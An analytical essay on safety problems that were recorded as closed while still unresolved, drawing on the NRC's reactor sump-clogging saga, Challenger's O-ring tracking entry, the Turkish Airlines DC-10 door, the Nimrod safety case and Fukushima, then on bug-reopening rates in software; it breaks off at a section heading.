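On 28 July 1992 the Swedish utility Sydkraft was restarting its Barsebäck 2 boiling-water reactor after annual maintenance. The reactor was at 1 or 2 per cent power when a leaking pilot valve caused a safety valve to open. Steam knocked 440 pounds of mineral wool off the surrounding equipment, and water washed about half of it into the pool. The two strainers then in use partly clogged. About an hour after the valve opened, one pump showed signs of cavitation. The operators reversed the flow to clean the strainers, then shut the reactor down without further trouble.

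Sydkraft's safety analysis had concluded that the strainers would not need cleaning in the first ten hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992). Sweden's regulator kept Barsebäck 2 and four similar reactors shut until the owners solved the problem.

The operators could recover because the Swedish owners had not relied on the ten-hour estimate alone. They had fitted older plants that had small strainers with equipment to reverse the flow and monitor the pressure drop, according to *The CSNI/PWG-1 international task group on ECCS reliability*, a 1990s conference paper. The paper also reports that regulators in many countries had considered clogging resolved before Barsebäck, although European tests in the late 1970s had already indicated that the American guide of 1974 was inadequate.

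Two months after the Barsebäck accident, the NRC told American owners that it was re-evaluating its decision against refits. Evidence also came from American plants. Strainers clogged at the Perry plant in Ohio in May 1992, before the Barsebäck accident, and again in March 1993. In September 1995, a strainer clogged at Limerick in Pennsylvania while a pump was running to cool the pool.

In these years investigators also had to account for dirt and corrosion products. The 1985 research had covered small particles mainly as a possible cause of wear in pumps and their seals, because they pass through a clean strainer. But once fibres cover the strainer, they form a mat that traps the particles, which makes it much harder for water to get through. The NRC now states that it closed A-43 without realising how much particles add to the resistance to flow.

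### The same danger under a new number

In 1996 the NRC asked owners of boiling-water reactors to evaluate their strainers and modify them if necessary, and it finished reviewing the results in 2001. Its work on these reactors raised the question of whether pressurised-water reactors needed the same treatment. The NRC opened Generic Issue 191, leaving the status of A-43 unchanged, and considered the new issue nearly resolved in September 1996 because a plan of action existed, according to the NRC's *Issue 191*. The issue was finally closed almost 23 years later.

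In July 2001 contractors at Los Alamos National Laboratory completed calculations for 69 cases, which represented the country's pressurised-water reactors but did not exactly match any of them. They found that large amounts of debris could collect on the strainers. The study was designed, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About PWR Sump Performance*, to establish whether clogging was plausible and whether regulators needed to act, and it could not determine which plants would fail.

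The NRC had also concluded in 1985 that the danger varied from plant to plant, but this time it made every owner investigate. In 2003 it asked for temporary precautions, and in 2004 it required each owner to set out a plan for evaluating its sump. By September 2005 all the owners had committed to modifying their strainers, except at three plants where the strainers had already been modified within the previous five years.

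That same month, the agency also warned that chemicals in the emergency water could react with materials in the containment and form solids, as tests by the NRC and the industry had shown. For example, some plants use trisodium phosphate to control the water's acidity, and phosphate can combine with calcium that dissolves out of certain insulation. The solids may then plug the fibre mat on the strainer. An owner could therefore have counted all the insulation, paint and dirt correctly and still have underestimated the blockage.

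The table matches the later discoveries to the assumptions behind the 1985 closure. The NRC had written some of these down, but others can only be inferred from subjects the research left out.

| What the 1985 closure relied on | What undermined it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Owners need to reconsider debris only when they change insulation | Foil peeled off insulation already in place at Susquehanna | 1988 |
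| The risk is too small to justify refitting existing plants | A pump at Barsebäck was in trouble within about an hour | 1992 |
| Debris means insulation, and fine particles pass through | Strainers clogged at American plants, and research showed that fibre traps particles | 1992 onwards |
| Paint was not part of the debris estimate | Coatings failed inside containments | By 1998 |
| Chemical reactions were not part of the research | Tests produced solids that could plug the mat | 2005 |
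| Debris that passes the strainer will not stop the pumps | Fibre might collect in the reactor core instead | By 2012 |

In *Generic Letter 98-04* (1998), the NRC warned owners about faulty paint and told them that its inspectors and others were still finding foreign material inside containments. Each discovery widened the search. By 2014, research on pressurised-water reactors had raised new questions about boiling-water reactors, whose strainers the NRC had accepted in 2001. The NRC and the owners were again considering whether those plants needed changes.

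### Closing only part of the problem

Industry representatives told the NRC in April 2010 that their new strainers and other measures had dealt with the danger. They wanted the agency to close the issue on the grounds that operators would probably detect a leak before a large pipe broke. The staff refused because some plants with a lot of fibrous insulation had not yet shown that their sumps would work. The staff had also just rejected tests that plant owners were using to claim that a break would produce less debris.

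In 2012 the agency approved three ways to close the issue. A plant with little fibre could use existing methods to show that less than 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly, about the weight of three sheets of office paper, would reach the core. Other plants could take more time to run tests or calculate the risk if they took extra precautions in the meantime. The third option was to use existing methods for the strainer and a risk calculation for the core.

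Many owners could already show that their strainers would work but wanted approval for a higher fibre limit in the core. The NRC sent them partial closure letters accepting the work on the strainers and stating that "only in-vessel effects remain an open issue". In-vessel effects occur when debris gets past the strainer and collects around the fuel. The NRC lists 15 sites that received such a letter.

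A letter like this is more useful than a register entry marked "resolved", because it separates two conclusions that rest on different evidence. Suppose a laboratory finds that fibre blocks a fuel assembly more easily than expected. The owner can use the result in the unfinished work without first persuading anyone to reopen a closed issue. If the laboratory instead finds that a certain strainer clogs under a lighter load than expected, the letter shows that this contradicts a conclusion the agency has accepted, and at which plants. The open part also gives the owner a reason to keep its extra precautions.

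Partial closure is limited because reviewers can leave open only the questions that someone has thought of. A partial closure letter written in 1985 would not have listed chemical solids. A plant can also keep running for years with a known gap in its safety argument, as these plants did.

In July 2019 the NRC's reactor office concluded that all affected owners had prevented blockage by installing larger strainers, and the research office closed Issue 191. The agency's record contains no comparable reason concerning debris in the core. It still lists plants where that question was open, although parts of the list appear to be older than the closure. The generic issue could close while some owners' replies to the 2004 letter remained unfinished, because the two were separate items. Finding out the state of a given plant therefore requires reading that plant's own letters.

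### The charge that the NRC was too slow

In October 2003, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, attacked the NRC's handling of the problem in a report by Lochbaum, *Regulatory Malpractice*. Lochbaum counted 68 reactors with the problem and only one where it had been fixed. He argued that the NRC was allowing plants to run without evidence that they met its own cooling rules.

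His best evidence on risk came from Los Alamos. Darby, Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *GSI-191*, a study they had finished in August 2001, estimated what clogging does to the frequency of core damage. In the NRC summary that Lochbaum quotes, the figure rises from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. He calls this a factor of 100, but

1.5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 45.

That is still a very large increase. If the higher figure held for all 69 reactors, the country could expect one damaged core roughly every hundred years. The NRC replied that most of the increase came from small breaks, where operators can do much to prevent damage. It also considered large breaks extremely unlikely and expected tough pipes to leak before they broke. The NRC's *Discovery of Sump Performance Issue* adds that the temporary precautions of 2003 gave further assurance while owners evaluated their plants.

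Lochbaum also accused the NRC of a double standard. In 1985 it had used general calculations to justify doing nothing at existing plants, but when general calculations pointed to a serious problem in 2001, it decided they were not specific enough to justify immediate action. He contrasted this with the NRC's response at the Maine Yankee plant, where in January 1996 it cut the permitted power within a month of receiving an anonymous allegation about a computer model.

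The comparison with Maine Yankee is imperfect, because the NRC could return that plant to a lower power level whose safety analysis did not use the suspect model, and there was no such fallback for a strainer. The equivalent would have been to shut down a large part of the American fleet, as Sweden had done with five reactors. A milder option was to make owners analyse their own plants at once. The NRC did not require a plan and schedule for that work until September 2004, three years after the 69 calculations.

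Evidence from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio partly supports each side. Los Alamos had rated the plant among the least vulnerable, but its owner found that debris could clog the sump, and the NRC graded the problem "Yellow", one step more serious than the "White" finding at Oconee. This supports the NRC's view that the general study was a poor guide to any one plant, but it also shows that a reassuring result from such a study was no reason to wait. By September 2003 the owner had installed a larger strainer and the NRC had accepted it, so at least one plant could do the work quickly.

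### Was the 1985 closure a mistake?

The NRC attributes its change of view to operating experience, new research and better engineering tools. This is a fair defence for the chemical solids and the effect of fine particles, where new knowledge made the closure out of date in the sense set out earlier. The chemical tests, for example, did not begin until 2004.

The defence is weaker for insulation. The agency knew in 1985 that its old method usually underestimated the blockage, and its staff had seen experiments in which jets destroyed fibrous insulation. They also knew the danger could grow. A 1982 survey had suggested that newer plants were moving away from fibrous insulation, but industry comments in 1983 reversed that finding, and some owners were replacing old insulation with fibreglass. According to Lochbaum, staff had written that ignoring the results at existing plants was "not acceptable",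 and had put the chance of a sump failure as high as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year at some plants.

The 1982 draft includes sample calculations for five plants, so Lochbaum overstates his case when he claims that the NRC dismissed the danger without a single plant-specific analysis. But those calculations could not settle the question for the other plants if, as the staff had found, the answer depended on each plant's design.

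The NRC's decision not to refit every plant was reasonable. A large pipe break was unlikely, a containment building might hold even if the core melted, and staff at four plants had warned that the agency's cost estimates could be too low. But given the evidence it already had, the agency was wrong to ask for no analysis at all. Its own staff estimated that an analysis cost $5,000, and in the letter that accompanied the closure the agency described the kind of plant that most needed one.

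The NRC could have closed only part of A-43 in 1985. Its full-scale tests gave it good grounds to close the question of air in the pumps, but it could have kept the question of debris open until each owner had checked its own plant. The reports from Susquehanna and Millstone three years later would then have gone to people who were still working on the problem.

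## How do hazards get signed off while the problem remains?

NRC staff made a decision to close the question of clogged strainers in 1985 and wrote down their reasons. By contrast, when staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center recorded a problem with the Space Shuttle's booster seals as closed on 23 January 1986, the manager responsible had refused to close it, according to his later testimony. Five days later one of the seals failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart with seven people aboard. Inquiries into the loss of a Turkish airliner, a British military aircraft and the Fukushima nuclear plant found other ways that people came to treat unresolved hazards as resolved.

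### Two rubber rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two thin rubber rings at each joint kept the hot gas in, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. If the first ring leaked, the second was supposed to hold. Marshall managed the boosters, and Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built them.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the weakness to a test in 1977. Thiokol had expected pressure inside the booster to tighten the joint, but the joint opened slightly, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. In December 1982 Marshall moved the joint to "Criticality 1", NASA's class for parts without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule that the joint must have a backup. Most of the paperwork on seal problems still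 listed the joint as having a backup, and the tracking system did so even five weeks after the accident.

Some flights came back with burnt rings. By March 1984 managers were accepting this on the strength of a calculation and a laboratory test. Hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, according to Thiokol's analysis, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. The margin was

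(0.095 − 0.090) ÷ 0.090 ≈ 5.6 per cent.

Later tests raised the second figure to 0.125 inches, but a flight in April 1985 showed that the first figure could be wrong. At the joint between a booster and its nozzle, the first ring lost 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed. The second ring held but lost 0.032 inches. Two months before the flight, the predicted maximum loss at that joint had been 0.070 inches for the first ring and 0.004 inches for the second.

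Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by placing a "launch constraint" on the next flight and every later one. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in place until someone had fixed the problem or could show that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived it six times in a row. He told the commission that a constraint meant he had to check, before each flight, whether the latest damage was still within what earlier flights and tests had shown to be acceptable.

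### "Because I was asked to do it"

On 6 December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his project director, Allan McDonald, to request closure of the seal problems, including the one that carried the launch constraint. He gave 17 reasons, including test results, plans for future tests and the work of a Thiokol task force. Four days later McDonald sent the request to Lawrence Wear at Marshall. In his letter McDonald also wrote that the seals would not be fully fixed for some time, and he enclosed Thiokol's plan for improving them.

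Russell told the commission that a problem normally came off the list once someone had corrected it and verified the correction. Thiokol was far from having done either. When Rogers asked why he had wanted to close the problem anyway, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

Russell recalled that the request came during a telephone conference between NASA and its contractors. Thiokol's staff heard that James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of engineering, wanted problems closed if they had been open for six months or more. This evidence is second-hand, because Kingsbury was not on the call. Russell also dated the call to around 9 December, three days after his own memo, so he had probably misremembered the date.

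Kingsbury had written to Mulloy in September that the seals needed priority attention, and may have seen no conflict between solving the problem and shortening the list. But an instruction to close the oldest entries applies to the problems that people have found hardest to solve.

After closure, the task force would have continued its work in Thiokol's laboratories as before, but nobody would have had to justify the seals before every launch. Commissioner Robert Rummel thought this was the purpose of closure: "Somebody doesn't want to be bothered with flight-by-flight reviews."

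Mulloy and Wear testified that they had rejected Thiokol's request to close the problem, but the staff who ran the tracking system entered "contractor closure received" on 18 December and marked the problem closed on 23 January. Both managers called these entries errors. The staff could have avoided them by reading McDonald's letter, which described an unsolved problem, or by asking Mulloy whether he agreed to the closure.

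### What the people deciding to launch did not know

Before each flight, NASA held a series of readiness reviews that began with the contractors and ended at headquarters. At Wear's review and at Mulloy's, a representative of Marshall's quality office normally had a list of the problems still open in the tracking system to check the review against. According to Wear, the representative was not warned about the seals before Challenger's flight because the system counted the problem as closed.

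The dates only partly fit this explanation. When headquarters held its review on 15 January, the system contained only the December entry, which recorded Thiokol's request. The entry that closed the problem came eight days later. Either the staff were already treating the request as a closure, or the warning was missing for another reason. The system was also out of date. When Challenger launched on 28 January, nobody had entered the further seal damage found on a shuttle launched on 12 January.

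Even a correct entry might not have reached senior managers. The Presidential Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme in Houston, nor Jesse Moore, who chaired the final review at headquarters, knew about the constraint or its six waivers. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to Houston, but Marshall had not done so. The briefing papers for earlier readiness reviews did not mention the constraint either.

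Houston had also given up another source of warnings. In 1983 its safety director, Martin Raines, proposed that Marshall should no longer have to report most problems and trends to the programme's managers. Raines later said he had wanted to streamline the system for the shuttle's "operational" phase, which NASA considered to have begun in late 1982. Senior officials were therefore already poorly placed to notice the false entry, which removed one of the last prompts for discussing the seals at Marshall.

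In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of seal damage. The managers concluded that flying could continue while engineers worked on a solution. The commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require fixing the problem before the next flight, so headquarters shares some of the responsibility.

An earlier closure had misled Moore more directly. At a readiness review in July 1985, the booster project told him that it had responded to the April damage by raising the air pressure used to check the nozzle joints for leaks. Moore left believing that the matter was closed. But air at the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, giving hot gas a path to the rings. After Marshall raised the pressure on nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 12 to 56 per cent.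 At 200 pounds it reached 88 per cent. According to the Presidential Commission, four nozzle joints checked at the higher pressure had already flown by the time of Moore's review, and all four had erosion.

The higher test pressure had a legitimate purpose. At 100 pounds, the putty could hold the air by itself, so the old check could pass a joint whose ring was not sealing. But a better leak check does not prevent erosion, and comparing damage with test pressure would have shown that the supposed remedy was probably making the erosion worse.

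The records also contained a warning about cold. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying at the forecast temperature, but the company's managers overruled them. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged seals, which were spread between 53 and 75°F without any obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights changes the picture:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damaged seals |
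|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Challenger launched at 31°F. Four cold flights are a small sample, but all the data came from flights that NASA and Thiokol had already inspected, and the comparison required no new test.

Historians have since disagreed about what kind of failure this was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission's view was that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known about the danger and failed to tell senior officials. The sociologist Diane Vaughan places more weight on the organisation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes her argument that NASA gradually redefined abnormal behaviour as normal, and that poor communication between its layers made this worse. The history of the seals supports her, since managers accepted more damage as the damage grew. But Marshall also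 broke a plain rule when it kept the constraint to itself, and gradual habituation does not fully excuse that.

### A plate that existed only on paper

NASA's tracking system listed an unfinished investigation as closed, and the records of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 listed a part that was not on the aircraft. On 3 March 1974 the plane lost a rear cargo door about ten minutes after leaving Paris and crashed in the forest of Ermenonville, killing all 346 people on board. In *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, the French accident investigation authority, BEA, attributes the loss of the door to a lock that had not engaged correctly.

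The door had a locking handle and a small vent door that closed with it. Neither should have closed unless the main latches were fully engaged, so a baggage handler who saw both shut could reasonably think the door was secure. But someone could force the handle shut if the mechanism gave way slightly. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had designed a support plate to prevent this. Investigators found no plate on the door in the wreckage, although the company's modification records for that aircraft listed it as installed, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

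McDonnell Douglas had introduced the plate because another DC-10 had lost its cargo door near Windsor, Canada, in 1972. Air rushed out of the hold, and the pressure remaining in the cabin pushed the floor down onto the control cables, but the crew landed safely. The BEA notes that the floor was lightly loaded at Windsor and heavily loaded at Ermenonville, but that both aircraft had poor ventilation between cabin and hold.

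The French inquiry, whose report Britain's accident investigators published in English as *8/1976 Turkish Airlines DC-10, TC-JAV, 3 March 1974* (1976), criticised the vents and cable routing as well as the door. According to the text copied in *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), all these dangers had become evident at Windsor, but "no efficacious corrective action had followed".

An inspector could have checked the record by looking at the door mechanism, but modification records exist so that other people need not repeat the inspection. Turkish Airlines had received the aircraft from the manufacturer with the work apparently done, and had little reason to take the door apart. The false entry may not have been deliberate. A worker can sign the papers of the wrong aircraft, or sign for a job he assumes a colleague has finished.

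Regulators had also given people less reason to check. SKYbrary's *DC10, en-route, Paris France, 1974* notes that the corrective actions after the Windsor accident were not compulsory. US congressional hearings later established that the FAA's head, John Shaffer, had dropped a planned compulsory order after the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division assured him that the company would get the changes made. Critics called this a "gentleman's agreement", and it certainly weakened oversight. But a compulsory order might not have saved this aircraft, because its papers already showed that it complied. An order would have helped only if it had also required someone to inspect the doors.

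### Forty per cent open

The people who accepted the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod surveillance aircraft could have found what was missing by reading the documents, without inspecting an aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed section of a hot-air pipe.

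BAE Systems prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, an article about the Haddon-Cave review. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot-air pipe, was in both.

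A safety case with open hazards can still be useful if everyone understands that it is unfinished. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and that the other parties could sign it off. He also found that BAE deliberately did not say how many hazards were still open.

That finding does not excuse QinetiQ or the project team, since anyone who counted the entries would have discovered the gap. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports, and the project team had not read them carefully. The team then had to deal with the hazards that BAE had left open, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong.

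He attributed the lack of curiosity to almost everyone assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years. If people already believe that an aircraft is safe, a safety case looks like paperwork to get through. The belief was understandable, but the flying record was weak evidence for it, because a dangerous design can go thirty years without causing a rare accident. Army Technology reported that George Baber, the air commodore who had led the project team, told the inquest that placing fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". He also accepted that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault.

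The ministry was also under financial pressure. Between 2000 and 2006 its logistics organisation had a "strategic goal" of cutting its output costs by 20 per cent, on top of wider budget cuts and repeated reorganisation. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* argues that all this drew attention away from airworthiness. This explains more persuasively why the ministry's staff were stretched than why an adviser would sign for reports it had not read.

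BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ said it would study the findings and learn from them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE had a point about the physical evidence, since most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could recover it. If the fire started in some other way, a better assessment of H73 might not have saved the crew. But the criticism of the safety case does not depend on how the fire started, because BAE's own documents recorded the open hazards. Haddon-Cave described how they came to be accepted as "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

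### A question left for the final report

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a reviewer asked the right question. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then Japan's nuclear regulator, was making plant owners recheck their reactors against new earthquake guidelines. In June 2009 its expert panel discussed an interim report from the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Yukinobu Okamura, an earthquake geologist, asked why the company had not considered the Jogan earthquake of 869. Sand found far inland showed that the earthquake had caused an enormous tsunami.

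TEPCO's representative answered that historical records showed little damage from the earthquake. Okamura did not accept this and raised the matter again. In July NISA nevertheless approved the interim report, which dealt mainly with shaking, and left tsunamis for the final report. NISA noted that research on the Jogan tsunami was under way and expected owners to respond to the results as appropriate. TEPCO had still not submitted the final report when a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011. NRC inspectors had relied on a similar promise of later analysis when they closed the flood question at Oconee.

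NISA could have asked for TEPCO's calculations before approving the report. In 2008 TEPCO had estimated that a Jogan-type tsunami might reach roughly 9 metres at the site. It had also estimated up to 15.7 metres for a different scenario, based on a 2002 assessment by a government earthquake research body. The ground around the four reactors most at risk was 10 metres above the sea, but the seawater pumps that helped cool them stood at 4 metres, so even the lower estimate threatened the plant's cooling. TEPCO told NISA about the Jogan estimate in September 2009, after the approval, and about the higher one only four days before the disaster.

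TEPCO argued that the science was unsettled. The 2002 assessment allowed for a great earthquake anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including places with no record of one, and TEPCO had asked a committee of civil engineers to study it. The 2011 earthquake was also larger than those in either scenario. These are fair reasons to doubt a particular wave height, but weaker reasons for leaving the pumps unprotected while the study continued.

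Japanese courts have mostly sided with TEPCO's former executives. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of professional negligence in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. The Supreme Court made the acquittals final in March 2025 for the two who were still alive. In a shareholder lawsuit, a court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable either, reasoning that a sea wall built for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the much larger one that struck.

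These rulings concern what individuals could be blamed for and what would have prevented the accident. They do not show that NISA was right to postpone the question without a deadline. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission took a harsher view in 2012, calling the disaster man-made and saying the regulator had come to serve the industry it regulated. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a demand that might have closed a plant for years would also have hurt the ministry's policy.

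### Independent in name

Marshall's quality office had a similar conflict. Its director reported to Kingsbury, the director of science and engineering, who was in charge of developing shuttle hardware and was said to have wanted old problems closed. The person who handled the tracking system's entries worked in the quality office. Even if Kingsbury never spoke to that office about the seals, its staff would have had to challenge their superior's wishes to keep the problem open.

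The shuttle's safety staff were also shrinking as the number of flights grew. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety overall, but only two of his 20 headquarters staff spent any time on the shuttle's reliability and quality. One spent a quarter of his time on it and the other a tenth. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion about cold seals on the night before the launch.

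QinetiQ's position was different because it was a separate company and BAE had no authority over it. Haddon-Cave found that the project team had never properly appointed QinetiQ to audit the safety case, and that QinetiQ had never clarified its role. Each side could therefore assume that the other knew how much checking was going on. Under those conditions, an adviser's signature can do more harm than having no adviser, because other people relax when they see it. Haddon-Cave later included independence among four principles he drew from the case in a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. He took the lessons to the nuclear industry in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

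Reviewers who are independent of a project can still miss hazards if they have too much to examine. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. At most four of its nine members could come from NASA, so outsiders held the majority. The panel examined the shuttle for years, from its management to its landing gear and tyres, but there is no sign that it examined the booster joints. A second panel had the narrower task of identifying hazards to shuttle crews, and met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA had intended it only for the design and test phases, and merged it into another group in 1981, the year a booster seal first came back from a flight damaged.

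## How often do closed problems come back?

Oconee, Challenger and Nimrod became well known because their closures failed, so they cannot show how common such failures are. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of closures, including those that held. The best figures come from software, where developers log bugs in databases that show when a report was closed and often when it was reopened. In large studies of open-source software, developers reopened between 6 and 26 per cent of closed reports. Comparable figures for safety closures in nuclear power or aviation are scarce, and the software figures are a poor substitute.

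### Reopened bugs

In *Studying re-opened bugs in open source software*, Shihab, Ihara and colleagues (2012) examined a programming tool, a web server and an office suite. They counted a bug as reopened if developers had closed it and it was later opened again. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Project | Closed reports studied | Reopened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse Platform 3.0 | 1,530 | 246 | 16.1% |
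| Apache HTTP Server | 14,359 | 927 | 6.5% |
| OpenOffice | 40,173 | 10,572 | 26.3% |

The shares of bugs reopened depend on which reports the researchers kept. Developers had resolved 3,903 of the Eclipse reports at least once, but Shihab and colleagues used only the 1,530 that they could match to a code change. *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems* (Tagra, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites other researchers' finding that developers reopened only 6 to 10 per cent of bugs in four Eclipse-family projects.

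Tagra and colleagues collected a much larger sample, from 589 open-source projects. Developers had reopened 25,376 of 413,780 closed bugs, or 6.1 per cent. Of the 370 reopened reports the researchers read, 24 per cent had been reopened for bookkeeping, for example to correct a field in the report. If that share held across all the projects, about 4.7 per cent of closed bugs were reopened for a more serious reason.

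*Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2012) examines the bug databases for Windows Vista and Windows 7. It gives only relative rates because Microsoft kept the overall reopening rate confidential. Bugs reported by customers were reopened 1.33 times as often as the average in Vista and 1.12 times as often in Windows 7. Bugs found by automatic code-checking tools were reopened less often than average, at 0.52 times the average rate in Vista and 0.73 times in Windows 7.

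The researchers also asked experienced Microsoft staff why bugs come back, and 358 replied. The most common explanation was that a developer had closed a bug because it was hard to reproduce, then reopened it when better instructions for reproducing it arrived. Others said that a developer had treated only a symptom, or that a later change had undone a good fix. Some bugs came back only because they had become more important, for example when a customer or a vice-president reported a problem that the team had earlier decided not to fix.

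### Fixes that did not work

A reopening rate counts records that people reopened, whereas *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined the fixes themselves in four large operating systems, including Linux. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, the share was 39 per cent. Developers who had never worked on the files concerned made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes.

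For security flaws, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, cite an earlier estimate that 12 per cent of fixes are incomplete, which in their usage includes fixes that create a new flaw. Their own search produced far fewer. They looked through 17 databases for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, whose descriptions contained words such as "incomplete" or "incorrect". They found 26 cases, although the kernel had more than 2,650 recorded security flaws:

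26 ÷ 2,650 ≈ 1 per cent.

The 12 per cent estimate does not come from the kernel alone, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But a search for the word "incomplete" can only find fixes that somebody has already questioned. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard entry for a flaw links to the patch intended to fix it but not to later corrections. The entry would therefore not direct readers to the evidence that the first fix had failed.

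Most of the 26 faulty fixes were found within 50 to 200 days. In one, a developer set the wrong variable, and nobody corrected the mistake for 1,564 days. The true delays are probably longer, because the sample cannot include faulty fixes that nobody has discovered yet.

### Flaws that attackers found again

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix for it. Security researchers at Google review each year's known zero-days and count how many resemble flaws that were already public. For 2020, Stone (2021) counted 6 out of 24 in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*. For the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least 9 out of 18. For the whole of 2022, Stone (2023) counted 17 out of 41 in *The ups and downs of 0-days*.

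Software makers often blocked only the route that a demonstration attack had used. Microsoft's first patch for an Internet Explorer flaw exploited in September 2019 failed to stop even the demonstration attack. The company issued another patch in November, but by January 2020 attackers were exploiting a close variant that needed only small changes to the earlier attack code. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, in 2013. A change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022.

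The figure of 17 out of 41, or 41 per cent, is a share of exploited flaws, not the rate at which patches fail. Calculating that rate would require the total number of patches. If, for illustration, the 17 variants went back to a pool of 10,000 earlier patches, the known failures would amount to 0.17 per cent of that pool. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports only 90 exploited zero-days for 2025. Such counts also leave out attacks that nobody detected, as Stone acknowledges.

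Still, the counts show that it is worthwhile for attackers to look for flaws related to old ones. That is a reason to check whether a patch removes the cause of a flaw, although the counts can't show how many patches fail to do so.

### Why these rates do not carry over

An unsound closure appears in a reopening rate only if someone discovers the problem and then reopens the old record. Leaving aside bookkeeping and changes of priority,

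share reopened = share unsound × chance of discovery × chance that the discoverer reopens the record.

A register can have a lower reopening rate than another without having sounder closures, if people find or reopen fewer of the unsound ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of closures are unsound in each of two registers. In the first, people discover 90 per cent of the unsound closures and reopen 90 per cent of those, so the reopening rate is 8.1 per cent. In the second, they discover 20 per cent and reopen half of those, so the rate is 1 per cent.

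Faulty fixes are much easier to discover in software than in most physical hazards. Thousands of people may use a faulty fix in a popular program on its first day, but a flood wall can stand for decades without a flood. The NRC estimated in 2010 that the Jocassee Dam would fail about once in 3,600 years. At that rate, there was only about a 1 per cent chance that a dam failure would test the wall at Oconee in forty years of operation. If a flood hazard has never been reopened, the reason may simply be that no flood has occurred.

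People may also be reluctant to reopen a record. Zimmermann and colleagues found fewer reopenings among bugs reported by people who had been either very successful or very unsuccessful at getting bugs fixed. They suggest that neither group argues much over a closed report, because experienced people know when a dispute is not worth the effort and people with little success may lack the confidence. Reopening rates may therefore partly reflect how persistent people are.

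Some organisations have no label for reopened problems. According to *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), only some software projects use a "reopened" status. One Microsoft employee wanted every leftover problem to get a new entry because a report that had been closed and reopened several times was hard to follow. The NRC similarly created a new entry, Generic Issue 191, when it took up the problem of clogged strainers again.

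Reopening rates can also overstate how often fixes fail. Testers at Microsoft sometimes reopened a correctly fixed bug because the repair had not yet reached the version they were testing. One employee wrote that "this happens all the time".

### Sampling closed items

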